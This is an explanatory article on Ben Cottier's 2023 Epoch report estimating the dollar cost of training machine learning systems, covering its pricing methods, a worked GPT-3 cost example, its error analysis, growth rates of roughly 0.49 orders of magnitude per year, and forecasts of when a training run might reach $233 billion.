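# Ben Cottier's 2023 Epoch report on the dollar cost of training machine learning systems

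## How the report turns training compute into dollars

To train a machine learning system, developers run a program that feeds it examples, measures its errors and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce those errors. For the largest systems, this takes so much arithmetic that the chips alone cost millions of dollars. Developers rarely publish what they spent, so outsiders have to estimate it. Ben Cottier did so for 124 systems from 2009 to 2022 in *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, which the research group Epoch (now Epoch AI) published on 31 January 2023. He estimated that the cost of training a notable system grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude (OOM), or roughly tripled, each year over that period, with a 90% confidence interval (CI) of 0.37 to 0.56 OOM. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and a 90% CI is a range that should contain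 the true value with 90% probability.

Researchers more often measure training by the amount of arithmetic it takes than by its cost in money. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A system's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs each second, written FLOP/s.

The amount of compute used to train a system isn't enough to determine what the training cost, because the price of computation keeps falling. On the price trend that Cottier used, a given number of FLOP cost about 17 times less in 2022 than in 2012. The dollar cost indicates how much a developer was willing to spend. Cottier wanted to know this mainly for forecasting, because AI progress depends on money as well as on the difficulty of the research, and the price of a training run limits who can afford to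 build transformative AI (AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did). He asked how fast the dollar cost was growing, whether the growth was steady, and which runs had cost the most so far.

### The two inputs

Most of the data came from two studies published the year before. For compute, Cottier relied on *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which gathered estimates for 123 "milestone" systems going back to 1952. To qualify, a paper had to involve learning, report experiments and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one criterion for notability: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important jump in performance, or deployment in a notable setting. Papers from 2020 onwards were too new for some of these criteria, so the researchers used their judgement to choose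 among them.

When a paper did not state its training compute, Sevilla and colleagues estimated it either by counting operations from the system's design and training data or by multiplying chip time by chip speed. They used both methods on a few papers, and the estimates differed by up to about a factor of two. They treated every entry as uncertain by that much in either direction.

The database covers only the final training run, the one that produced the released system. According to Epoch's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a shorter web version of the paper, this is because researchers generally do not report the compute used for their experiments and trial runs.

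Cottier used the database as it stood on 20 August 2022. He kept the 124 systems that had a compute estimate and had appeared after 2006, roughly when good price data begin, and called these "all systems". He classed 25 of them, from late 2015 onwards, as "large-scale" because they used unusually large amounts of compute for their time. Most of the 25 came from the large-scale group in the earlier paper, and he picked five newer ones by eye from a plot, including Google's language models PaLM and Minerva.

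The other input is the price of computation. Most developers train on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many calculations in parallel and were first designed for drawing images. In *Trends in GPU price-performance*, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022) merged two older datasets to cover 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and NVIDIA released between 2006 and 2021. They divided each GPU's speed by its purchase price to get its price-performance in FLOP/s per dollar. Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years (95% CI: 2.24 to 2.72).

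Price-performance seemed to improve faster for the dataset's 26 GPUs that machine learning researchers commonly used, doubling every 2.07 years. But the difference was not statistically significant, and Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspected that it partly reflected laboratories buying better chips over time. Cottier used the trend for all 470 GPUs. Price-performance has kept rising since then. Epoch AI later calculated that NVIDIA's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its 2016 P100.

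### From chip time to FLOP

If developers published everything, costing a run would take one line:

> hardware cost = (training time ÷ replacement time) × number of chips × price per chip

Replacement time is how long the developer uses a chip before swapping it for a newer one. Suppose a developer buys 1,000 chips at $10,000 each, keeps them for two years and trains one system on all of them for 73 days. The acquisition cost, or full up-front price of the hardware, is $10 million. The training run takes a tenth of the two years, so its share of that price, the amortised cost, is $1 million. Every estimate in the 2023 report is an amortised cost.

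Another method is to multiply the chip-hours by the hourly price of renting the same chip from a cloud company. This has the advantage of including electricity and maintenance, but it also includes the cloud company's profit, so Cottier regarded the result as an upper bound and used purchase prices instead.

Both calculations need the training time and the number of chips, and developers often disclose neither. They more often disclose enough for someone else to estimate the training compute. Compute can stand in for the missing figures, because a chip in training performs FLOP at its peak speed multiplied by its utilisation rate, the share of the peak that it actually achieves. Dividing training compute by that achieved speed gives the total chip time, which is the same thing as training time multiplied by number of chips. Putting this into the formula above, and writing price-performance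 for peak speed divided by price, gives the version that Cottier used:

> hardware cost = training compute ÷ (price-performance × utilisation rate × replacement time)

The product in brackets is the number of FLOP that one dollar's worth of hardware delivers before its owner retires it.

Cottier set the utilisation rate at 35% and the replacement time at two years for every system. No chip runs at its theoretical peak for long in training, because it has to wait for data from memory and other chips, and because not every calculation splits evenly across its processing cores. Epoch recommended assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, and Cottier took the midpoint. He noted that 35% might be slightly low, since language models seemed to make up a minority of his sample.

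The two-year figure comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, which also used an estimate of how much computation a dollar buys. Lennart Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) puts her utilisation rate at about one third, close to Cottier's.

The calculation assumes that the chips run day and night for those two years. Given both constants, a chip does as much work in its lifetime as it would in 22 million seconds, or about eight and a half months, at full speed. If either constant is wrong by the same factor for all systems, every dollar figure changes by that factor, but the growth rate doesn't change. This is one reason Cottier trusted his growth rates more than his individual costs, which he warned could be several times too high or too low.

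### Two ways to price the hardware

Cottier estimated price-performance in two ways. Method 1 uses the value of the trend line for all GPUs on the system's publication date. This requires only that date and a compute estimate, so Cottier could apply it to all 124 systems without knowing what hardware each one used.

Cottier explained why this method is unrealistic. Developers buy their chips months or years before they publish. Chips also come out at irregular intervals, each with its own speed and price, so the chips on sale don't follow a smooth trend line. And a laboratory may train on chips older than the best on the market.

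Method 2 uses the price and peak speed of the GPU that the developers used. To identify it, Cottier searched most of the publications for hardware terms, spending about two minutes on each, and found a specific chip for 78 of the 124 systems. The 48 systems that used NVIDIA GPUs make up the Method 2 sample. At least 25 others used TPUs, Google's own training chips, for which he had not collected prices. The Method 2 sample therefore lacks some of the most expensive of the 124 systems, such as PaLM and DeepMind's Go-playing programs.

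The GPU prices are uncertain because NVIDIA publishes no suggested retail prices for its data-centre GPUs. Cottier gathered prices from press releases, news articles and expert estimates, and used the credible figure dated closest to each chip's release.

### GPT-3 worked through

Method 2 needs a system's training compute and the chip it was trained on. For example, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, gives the training compute and identifies the chip as NVIDIA's V100.

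The compute figure comes from the size of the model and its training data. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has about 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations as the prediction, which brings the total to 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP in all. OpenAI left the attention operation out of this calculation, which typically accounts for less than 10% of the total in models of this kind.

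For the V100, Cottier used a price of $9,030 after adjusting for inflation and a peak speed of 112 trillion FLOP/s. The rest is arithmetic:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 112 × 10¹² FLOP/s ÷ $9,030 | 1.24 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar |
| Adjust for utilisation | × 0.35 | 4.34 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per dollar |
| Multiply by two years in seconds | × 63,072,000 | 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar |
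| Divide compute by the result | 3.14 × 10²³ ÷ 2.7 × 10¹⁷ | about $1.1 million |

Calculating from chip time gives the same cost. At 35% of peak performance, training GPT-3 takes about 2.2 million V100-hours. A V100 that costs $9,030 and runs for two years costs about $0.52 an hour, so the training run costs about $1.1 million. This is equivalent to using about 127 GPUs for their full two years.

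OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a cluster that Microsoft provided, so it did not own the hardware. The estimate is what it cost the hardware's buyer to use it for training, not what OpenAI paid or what Microsoft would have charged an ordinary customer.

Method 1 estimates that GPT-3 cost $700,000 to train. That figure implies a trend-line value of about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar in mid-2020, roughly 1.6 times the V100's value.

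### Why the two methods disagree

GPT-3 is typical, since Method 2 gives costs about twice as high as Method 1 on average for the same systems. Cottier traced most of the gap to the kind of chip. NVIDIA's consumer GPUs, sold for computer games, kept up with the trend line when he plotted them at the dates of the systems that used them. Its data-centre GPUs were below the line by a factor of 2.5 on average, although the more recent ones, the V100 and the A100, started out much closer to it.

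Cottier offered two explanations for the shortfall. NVIDIA probably charges a large premium on data-centre chips, perhaps as a starting point for negotiations with big customers. These chips also have faster connections to one another, which matters a great deal when hundreds of them train one model, but FLOP/s per dollar does not account for connection speed.

Delay adds to the effect. If price-performance doubles every 2.46 years, a chip released two years before the system's publication is already behind the line by a factor of about 1.8. That lag is roughly the average Cottier inferred from the use of the V100. Still, the consumer GPUs stayed near the line despite their delays, which suggests that the premium matters more.

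The two methods measure speed differently, so the factor of two does not quite compare like with like. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu built their trend from speeds in 32-bit arithmetic. For individual chips, Cottier used the highest available speed. On recent NVIDIA GPUs this comes from special circuits called tensor cores, which do much of the work with less precise 16-bit numbers. The V100 reaches only about 14 trillion FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, an eighth of the figure in the table, and at that speed Method 2 would have put the cost of GPT-3 at about $9 million. Cottier's choice makes sense for large projects, whose engineers have good reason to use the faster mode. But it hides part of the data-centre premium and makes the two methods agree more closely than they would if both used the same measure of speed.

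Cottier considered Method 2 more accurate for estimating the cost of an individual system. He leaned towards Method 1, which covers more than twice as many systems, for estimating how costs grew over time.

### What the figure covers

Whichever method produces it, the result is a share of the purchase price of the GPUs, in 2020 dollars, for one successful run. It does not include the electricity. For GPT-3, Cottier started from a published estimate of 1,287 megawatt-hours and an average US price of $0.13 per kilowatt-hour, which comes to about $167,000, or 15% of the Method 2 figure. Nor does it include the switches and cables that join the GPUs together. Cottier listed several other costs of developing and running a system that he made no attempt to estimate:

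- compute for experiments and failed training runs
- compute for collecting and preparing the training data
- the work of the people who do the research and run the experiments
- maintenance of hardware and software
- operational support, including hiring and management
- compute and labour for fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to particular applications
- compute for inference, meaning the use of the finished model

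Some of these costs could well exceed that of the final run. Developers often train a system several times to find good settings, and Sevilla and colleagues noted that papers often do not report how much compute that took. Companies that make their own chips also have development costs that no purchase price includes. Google may pay less per hour for a TPU than its cloud customers do, but it first had to pay to develop several generations of them.

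## How far a single cost estimate can be wrong

Cottier had no access to developers' accounts, so he could not check his figures against actual bills. In the report's appendices, he compared his estimates for three well-known systems with other people's, which were all higher.

| System | Cottier's estimate | Outside estimates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | $1.1 million (Method 2) | $4.6 million | 4 |
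| PaLM | $3.2 million (Method 1) | $9.2, $17 and $23.1 million | 3 to 7 |
| AlphaGo Zero | $1.5 million (Method 1) | $35 million | 23 |

All the outside figures use the price of renting chips from a cloud company, where Cottier used purchase prices.

### GPT-3: speed and hourly price

The gap between the GPT-3 estimates is the easiest to explain because both start from the same training compute. In *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, an article for the cloud company Lambda, Chuan Li calculated that training would take 355 years on a single V100 and multiplied that time by an hourly rental price.

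| | Cottier | Li | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed achieved per chip | 39 trillion FLOP/s (35% of peak) | 28 trillion FLOP/s (25% of peak) | 1.4 |
| Chip time | 2.2 million hours | 3.1 million hours | 1.4 |
| Price per chip-hour | $0.52 | $1.50 | 2.9 |
| Cost | $1.1 million | $4.6 million | about 4 |

Li's speed estimate was closer to the truth. Li doubled the V100's 32-bit speed to get 28 trillion FLOP/s, expecting real training to fall well short of the tensor cores' peak. Cottier cited about 25 trillion FLOP/s for GPT-3, a figure David Patterson and colleagues reported in 2021 on OpenAI's behalf. With that speed, Method 2 gives about $1.8 million, and the rest of the gap comes from the hourly price.

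### Why rental prices run high

The outside estimates for PaLM come from a 2022 blog post by Lennart Heim, who calculated the cost in three ways. Multiplying chip time by Google's rental price gave $17 million. He also started from training compute, as Cottier did, but used a rental price instead of the purchase price, which gave $23.1 million. Pricing the job on A100s rented from Lambda gave $9.2 million.

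Anyone can repeat the first calculation, because Google published the chip time. In a forum comment, Heim quoted the figures as 6,144 TPU v4 chips for 1,200 hours and 3,072 of them for another 336 hours, or 8.4 million chip-hours. He put the cost at "$11M+" in the same comment, which is about $1.31 per chip-hour. The $17 million estimate works out to about $2.02 per chip-hour, and Cottier's $3.2 million to $0.38. So even when the chip time is public, the choice of price can change the estimate several-fold.

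Cottier thought the outside estimates were at least twice the developers' true costs because he believed they all used on-demand prices, the rates for renting by the hour with no commitment. In August 2022, Google Cloud discounted its on-demand price for the TPU v4 by 37% for a one-year commitment and 55% for a three-year one. Google presumably still made a profit at the lowest price, so running its own chips must have cost it less. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) also found, in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, that some of the quotes they requested from cloud providers were substantially below the published prices.

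This argument is weaker for GPT-3. Cottier treated Li's $1.50 as an on-demand price, but Li described it as the lowest three-year reserved price. If Li's description is right, the price already includes the discount for a long commitment.

Even after the 55% discount, the $23.1 million figure for PaLM comes to $10.4 million, three times Cottier's. This gap is the main reason he thought his own estimates were probably too low.

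### AlphaGo Zero and the price of its hardware

DeepMind did not publish how many TPUs it used to train AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. The blog post *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) infers the number from the games. In the shorter of DeepMind's two experiments, the program played 4.9 million games in 72 hours, taking about 0.4 seconds per move. At 211 moves per game, this would have required 1,595 machines with four TPUs each. Renting those for 72 hours at $6.50 per TPU-hour would have cost about $3 million. The longer experiment had 29 million games and a network with twice as many layers, so it would have cost about 12 times as much, or $35 million.

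The blogger acknowledged that the hourly rate probably included a healthy margin. It was about 20 times what Google Cloud charged for a GPU at the time.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, also said in a 2017 *Wired* article that the hardware cost up to $35 million. Cottier didn't fully trust the article, but he took the figure to be the purchase price of the TPUs. Since DeepMind had probably also used them for other work, he concluded that AlphaGo Zero's share was at least half, or about $17 million.

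That conclusion doesn't fit the way Cottier costed everything else. He spread the price of hardware over two years. The longer experiment lasted about 40 days, or 5.5% of that time, and 5.5% of $35 million is $1.9 million. A news story, *Self taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go*, gives Hassabis's figure as $25 million, oddly for just four TPUs, which would make the share $1.4 million. If DeepMind kept the chips busy for the rest of the two years, the hardware price supports Cottier's original $1.5 million.

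Cottier mentioned one much closer estimate, $2.8 million by Cotra and Davidson, but it is a poor check because they used the same training compute as he did and differed only in how many FLOP they thought a dollar would buy.

### Two systems with reported costs

Better evidence came later, when Cottier and colleagues compared their 2024 estimates for two language models with some information the developers had disclosed about their spending. The 2024 estimates include electricity and more of the hardware than the 2023 report did.

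Meta's training log for OPT-175B, its attempt to replicate GPT-3, lists a cost of $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million over 793.5 hours. The estimate based on purchase price was only $0.7 million. The whole project for the open model BLOOM cost about $3 million. The final run used 37% of the project's energy, so it cost perhaps $1.2 million, compared with an estimate of $0.8 to $0.9 million. The 2023 report's two-year rule gives about $1 million for BLOOM's 1.16 million A100-hours, at $15,000 per chip.

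Estimates based on purchase prices were too low in both cases, by less than a factor of three. But the reported costs may reflect rental prices. BLOOM's web page describes its budget as the "equivalent" of $2–5 million in cloud computing.

### The error budget

For his other check, Cottier listed every source of error he could think of in Method 2, estimated the size of each, and multiplied the estimates together.

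| Source of error | Basis for the figure | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk discounts on GPUs | Guess that big buyers pay half price, applied to the 77% of systems with industry involvement | × 0.61 |
| Falling GPU prices | Average of a 43% fall (from the trend line) and a 7% fall (from six GPUs) | × 0.75 |
| Cloud companies' margins | Guess that one system in five cost three times as much because its developer rented chips | × 1.4 |
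| Electricity | The GPT-3 example | × 1.2 |
| Switches, cables and other hardware | Guess, anchored to the figure for electricity | × 1.2 |

Two of Cottier's five corrections to Method 2, for bulk discounts and falling prices, would on their own put the true cost at 0.46 times the estimate. The other three raise it by a factor of 2.0. The five corrections multiply to 0.93, so Cottier judged Method 2 to be about right on average. He wrote that this surprised him and that he had not adjusted the numbers to make them cancel.

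Few of these numbers are measurements. Cottier counted the systems with industry involvement, looked up the price histories of six GPUs and had an energy figure for one model. He guessed the size of the bulk discount, the share of developers who rented and the cost of the other hardware. The cloud margin is also partly a guess. He started from Google's 55% discount and rounded up to 67%, in part because two thirds was a convenient number.

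Cottier's correction for falling GPU prices averages a theoretical fall of 43% and an observed fall of 7%. The theoretical figure assumes that old chips lost value as fast as new ones improved over the typical two years between a GPU's release and a system's publication. The prices he found had changed by between a 20% fall and a 20% rise, although a chip shortage around 2020 had pushed some of them up. He used the average, 25%, in the calculation but labelled it 16% in one place. Using only the observed 7% would change the overall result from 0.93 to about 1.15, a small difference.

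Cottier's guess about the cost of other hardware matters more. He wrote that he would be surprised if it were much more than 20% of the price of the GPUs, but he and his colleagues later estimated that it was about equal to the price of the chips. That would raise the overall result to about 1.6.

The budget also fits a single system poorly, because its correction of 1.4 for cloud margins is an average over four developers who pay no margin and one who pays three times the cost. No actual developer pays that average. With Cottier's other numbers, a company that bought its chips at half price would have a true cost of about 0.54 times the estimate. If it instead rented chips from a cloud company that had bought them at half price, its true cost would be about 1.6 times the estimate.

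### From separate ranges to one range

Even if the errors cancel on average, they won't cancel for every system. To see how far off a single estimate could be, Cottier put a 90% CI on each input to the formula.

| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPU price | 0.5 to 2 times the figure used | Observed swings of about 1.5 times, widened to be cautious |
| Training compute | 0.5 to 2 times the figure used | The range given by Sevilla and colleagues |
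| Utilisation rate | 10% to 60% | Eleven published figures, most of them between 20% and 50% |
| Replacement time | One to four years | Judgement, from how often NVIDIA releases new chips and how soon developers adopt them |

If every input were at its most expensive extreme, the true cost would be about 28 times the estimate. That is very unlikely when the errors are independent, because some will usually offset others. For example, three independent ranges of a factor of two combine to a factor of about 3.3, rather than the 8 that comes from multiplying them.

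Cottier combined the ranges by simulating the cost in 10,000 runs, drawing a new random value for each input in every run. The middle 90% of the results ranged from 0.2 to 5 times the Method 2 estimate.

More detailed work has narrowed this uncertainty only slightly. Cottier and colleagues gave a range of 0.3 to 4 times their estimate of hardware and energy costs for systems trained on GPUs. The range was still 0.2 to 5 times for systems trained on TPUs, whose prices they had to infer because Google doesn't sell them.

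After reasoning about the errors himself, Cottier adjusted for other people's much higher estimates. He finally estimated that the true cost was twice the Method 2 figure, with a 90% CI of 0.4 to 10 times that figure. For GPT-3, this means about $2.3 million, with a range of under $0.5 million to $11 million. Li's estimate of $4.6 million is well within that range.

The evidence for the doubling is thin. Cottier divided the discounted PaLM estimate of $10.4 million by $6.4 million, which is twice his Method 1 figure and stands in for the missing Method 2 one. He got 1.6 and rounded it up to 2. He had chosen the highest of Heim's three estimates because its method was the most like his own. If he had applied the same discount to the $17 million estimate, he would have got 1.2, which would hardly have justified an adjustment. The OPT-175B and BLOOM figures suggest that he was right to adjust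 upwards, but he didn't have that comparison in 2023.

### Errors in level and errors in growth

A growth rate can still be informative despite an uncertainty of this size, because most of these errors affect the level of costs much more than their growth. Cottier held the utilisation rate and the replacement time constant, so an error in either moves every point on a logarithmic plot up or down by the same distance and leaves the slope of the line through them unchanged.

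Errors that vary from system to system add scatter around the trend line, but they don't change its slope much if they are unrelated to the date. Cottier tested this for training compute by fitting the trend to 1,000 random resamples of the data, each time multiplying each system's compute by a random factor between 0.5 and 2. This moved the ends of the 90% CI for the growth rate by at most 0.01 OOM per year.

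An error that changes over time alters the slope of the cost trend. If developers achieved 20% utilisation in 2012 and 40% in 2022, assuming 35% throughout would make the early systems look too cheap and the late ones too expensive, overstating growth by 0.03 orders of magnitude (OOM) per year. Bulk discounts would have a similar effect if most developers paid full price at the start of the period and half price at the end. Both effects are small compared with the 0.49 OOM per year that Cottier found. To account for half of that growth, an error would have to change by a factor of almost 300 in ten years.

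The choice of price data has had little effect on the estimated growth rate of costs. When Cottier applied both of his methods to the same 48 systems, Method 2 gave costs about twice as high but the same growth rate. Cottier and colleagues also found that using cloud prices roughly doubled their cost estimates, but estimated growth was 2.5 times per year with cloud prices and 2.4 times with purchase prices.

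Changing which systems are in the sample can matter more. When they left out the systems trained on TPUs, which cut their sample from 41 to 22, the estimated growth in cost rose to about 3 times per year. Method 2 in the 2023 report also leaves out TPU systems, and applying the same correction to every cost can't make up for that.

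## The growth rates and the extrapolation to a spending limit

On the trend that Cottier fitted in his report for Epoch AI, training a notable system cost about two cents in mid-2009 and $80,000 in mid-2022. A straight line through the dollar figures can't describe growth like that, so he fitted one to the logarithm of the cost, a method called log-linear regression:

> log₁₀(cost) = a + b × date

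The slope b is the growth rate in orders of magnitude (OOM) per year. Costs grow by a factor of 10^b each year, so a slope of 0.5 means a factor of about 3.2.

The slope depends on which systems are in the data. Cottier used bootstrapping to measure how much. He drew systems at random from his list, allowing repeats, so that some appeared several times in a draw and others not at all. He fitted a line to each draw and recorded its slope. After 1,000 draws, he took the average slope as his growth rate and the 5th and 95th percentiles as the ends of the 90% CI.

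| Sample | Number of systems | OOM per year (90% CI) | Growth per year (90% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1, all systems | 124 | 0.51 (0.45 to 0.57) | 3.2 times (2.8 to 3.7) |
| Method 2, all systems | 48 | 0.44 (0.34 to 0.52) | 2.8 times (2.2 to 3.3) |
| Weighted mixture of the two | – | 0.49 (0.37 to 0.56) | 3.1 times (2.3 to 3.6) |
| Method 1, large-scale systems | 25 | 0.2 (0.1 to 0.4) | 1.6 times (1.3 to 2.5) |

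At 0.49 OOM per year, costs double about every seven months. At 0.2, they double every 18 months.

### A shortcut to the same growth rate

Method 1's growth rate follows almost directly from two earlier results. The method divides compute by price-performance, and on a logarithmic scale division becomes subtraction. So the growth rate of cost is the growth rate of compute minus that of price-performance. Sevilla and colleagues had found that training compute doubled every 5.6 months between 2010 and 2022, which is 0.65 OOM per year, although they rounded it to 0.7. Price-performance grew by 0.12 OOM per year, which gives:

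> 0.65 − 0.12 = 0.53 OOM per year

Cottier attributed the small difference from 0.51 to the slightly different sets of systems. The regression therefore adds little to what the two earlier studies had found. But the subtraction splits the growth in compute, about 4.3 times per year in Cottier's sample, into a factor of 1.3 from cheaper hardware and a factor of 3.2 from higher spending.

The mixture of the two growth rates is also less informative than it looks. Cottier combined their probability distributions, and the result implies a weight of about 70% on Method 1. But both methods give the same growth rate for the 48 systems their samples share, so the gap between 0.51 and 0.44 comes from the choice of systems, not from how Cottier priced the chips.

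### Other date ranges

Cottier repeated the regressions on parts of the period. He split the data at September 2015, when the first large-scale systems appeared, and for Method 1 he also tried using only the data from after the last of DeepMind's AlphaGo programs.

| Period | Method 1, OOM per year | Method 2, OOM per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 to 2022 | 0.51 (124 systems) | 0.44 (48 systems) |
| 2009 to August 2015 | 0.55 (23 systems) | 0.84 (9 systems) |
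| September 2015 to 2022 | 0.44 (101 systems) | 0.35 (39 systems) |
| 20 October 2017 to 2022 | 0.58 (83 systems) | – |

Method 1 gives growth rates between 0.44 and 0.58 orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, depending on the period covered, and the confidence intervals mostly overlap. Method 2 is much less stable. Its estimates range from about 0.34 to 0.84 OOM per year (2.2 to 6.9 times per year), and the 90% confidence intervals of the lowest and highest don't overlap. Cottier gave the highest estimate little weight because it is based on nine systems, and he expected that more data would make Method 2 about as stable as Method 1.

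The confidence intervals also become much wider when the early years are excluded. For Method 1, the interval is 0.12 OOM wide over the full period but 0.34 OOM wide from September 2015, even though 101 of the 124 systems remain. Cottier thought this was because costs varied more after 2015. The shorter period probably matters too, since the same scatter makes the slope less certain over seven years than over thirteen.

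Moving the start of the period from September 2015 to October 2017 raises Method 1's growth rate from 2.8 to 3.8 times per year. The later start excludes 18 systems, including all the AlphaGo programs, each of which had set a cost record. A few very expensive systems near the start of a period can flatten the trend, especially in a smaller sample.

### Why large-scale systems seemed to slow down

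Cottier concluded that the cost of the most expensive training runs was growing significantly more slowly than the cost of notable systems as a whole. He used this result in his own forecasts several years later, but it is much weaker than the result for all systems.

The two trends give contradictory results when extended to the start of 2030. The average notable system would cost $500 million (90% CI: $90 million to $3 billion), but the average large-scale system only $80 million (90% CI: $6 million to $700 million). The lines cross around the end of 2026, after which a typical system would cost more than one that counts as unusually large. Cottier acknowledged that the two growth rates could not stay this far apart for long.

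Cottier thought the growth was slow mainly because the sample gives a lot of weight to outliers and the early ones were extreme. By Method 1, AlphaGo Zero cost $1.5 million in 2017, about 5,000 times the trend value for its date. No system cost more until about four years later, when the language model Megatron-Turing NLG reached $2.1 million. In 2022, PaLM cost more than twice as much as AlphaGo Zero, but that was only about 50 times the trend value for its date.

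The pattern doesn't depend entirely on DeepMind's Go programs, because it also appears in the Method 2 sample, which lacks them. In that sample, Google's translation system GNMT set a cost record of $300,000 in September 2016, about 1,300 times the trend value. GPT-3 set the next record more than three and a half years later. Method 2 also gives a growth rate of 0.2 orders of magnitude per year for large-scale systems, but this estimate is based on only six systems, and Cottier advised against using it.

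Cottier thought the early outliers made the future cost of large-scale systems more uncertain but didn't undermine his conclusion. The way these systems were selected is a further problem. Sevilla and colleagues first chose them by intuition, then found a numerical threshold to justify the choice, based on how far a system's compute exceeded that of others from around the same time. They warned that the group's slower growth might be noise. They also found that among systems that had set a compute record, growth was as fast after September 2015 as before.

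Cottier and colleagues later tested this kind of selection by comparing several ways of choosing frontier models from a larger database. Most gave similar growth in cost, but choosing models by their distance above the compute trend produced a flatter line. They explained that this rule sets an artificially flat minimum and so excludes many earlier models. The early models that remain are the ones with the most compute, so the line starts too high. Their preferred rule, taking any model that was among the ten most compute-intensive at its release, gave growth of 2.4 times per year, compared with 1.6 times for the large-scale systems in the 2023 report. So at least part of the slowdown that Cottier saw in 2023 probably came from how he and his predecessors picked the systems.

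### Extrapolating to $233 billion

Cottier used the growth rates to forecast when the most expensive training run would cost $233 billion, or 1% of the United States' gross domestic product (GDP) in 2021. He took the 1% from Cotra's 2020 draft report. According to Epoch AI's 2022 summary of that report, Cotra assumed that no developer would spend more than 1% of the largest country's GDP on a training run, a limit she based on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. Cottier was highly uncertain about the true limit, but thought that this amount would at least be an important threshold for global investment in AI.

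He started from Minerva, the most expensive system in his data, which came out at the end of June 2022 and cost $3.27 million by Method 1. In powers of ten, Minerva's cost is 10^6.51 dollars and the limit is 10^11.37 dollars. The number of years between them is the difference in exponents divided by the growth rate:

> 2022.5 + (11.37 − 6.51) ÷ 0.49 ≈ 2032

The 90% CI for the growth rate gives a range of 2031 to 2036. With the large-scale rate of 0.2 OOM per year, the same calculation gives 2047, with a range of 2035 to 2071.

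Cottier rounded the large-scale growth rate to one significant figure because the sample was small. The unrounded value was about 0.25 (90% CI: 0.16 to 0.34), and using it would move the date from 2047 to 2042 and narrow the range to about 2037 to 2053.

The forecast depends far more on whether the growth continues than on the starting cost. If Minerva had really cost ten times as much, the date would move from 2032 to 2030 at the faster growth rate and from 2047 to 2042 at the slower one. Uncertainty about individual costs therefore has a limited effect on this kind of forecast.

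### Forecasts adjusted by judgement

Cottier didn't expect training costs to keep growing at the historical rate. He looked for the constant growth rate that would best predict the cost of training a transformative AI system. He began by mixing the growth rates for all systems and for large-scale systems, which gave 0.39 orders of magnitude per year (90% CI: 0.13 to 0.55).

Cottier then checked whether this was plausible. Starting from Minerva, spending would reach about $200 billion in 2035. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $257.6 billion in 2021, and he found it implausible that the company would spend most of that on one training run. He thought the chance that someone would spend $200 billion on a single run by 2035 was more than 10% but not more than 50%, so he wanted a growth rate below 0.4.

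Two other arguments pushed him in the same direction. Cotra expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025, because raising money would become noticeably harder once a training run cost about $1 billion. And Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had argued that the recent growth in compute would soon lead to absurd costs. Cottier turned these considerations into two forecasts:

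| | Independent impression | All-things-considered view |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction from 0.39 OOM per year | 25% | 50% |
| Growth rate, OOM per year (90% CI) | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.4) | 0.2 (0.1 to 0.3) |
| Highest cost in 2025 (90% CI) | $200 million ($29 million to $800 million) | $380 million ($55 million to $1.5 billion) |
| Year that cost reaches $233 billion (90% CI) | 2036 (2032 to 2065) | 2040 (2033 to 2062) |

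The independent impression is Cottier's own assessment of the evidence. In the all-things-considered view, he gave more weight to other people's opinions, especially Cotra's. He wrote that he chose the sizes of both reductions by intuition. He also set the starting costs partly by intuition. Extending the trend for all systems from Minerva gives about $60 million for the start of 2025, and Cottier raised this because he thought his method underestimated costs in several ways.

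The formula gives dates about a year earlier than those in the table. Cottier suspected that the simulation software he used had caused the difference. It probably arises because $200 million and $380 million are averages of distributions in which a few very high values pull the average up. The midpoints of his ranges on a logarithmic scale are about $150 million and $290 million. Starting from those gives late 2035 and mid-2039, close to his dates of 2036 and 2040.

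The ranges of years are probably too wide for 90% intervals. When Cottier put his full distribution for the growth rate into the simulation, he got nonsensical results, such as predictions of 100 years. He therefore ran it with only the lowest and highest growth rates and took the outer ends of the results. The late end of the second forecast, 2062, roughly corresponds to a starting cost of $55 million and growth of 0.1 OOM per year. Both inputs are unlikely to be so low at once.

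A more serious weakness is that the large-scale trend affects both forecasts through the 0.39 figure. If the way of choosing systems made that trend too flat, 0.39 was too low even before Cottier reduced it further. He also expected periods of two to five years in which growth would exceed 0.3 OOM per year, as investors responded to AI's effects on the economy. A constant rate doesn't allow for such surges, so even on his own view the forecast for 2040 was a poor guide to the next few years.

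### Two earlier projections

Cotra had assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that the cost would then double every two years, or grow by 0.15 OOM per year. At that rate, spending would reach $233 billion at about the end of 2040, almost the same date as in Cottier's all-things-considered forecast. The two forecasts aren't independent, because Cottier had lowered his growth rate partly out of deference to Cotra.

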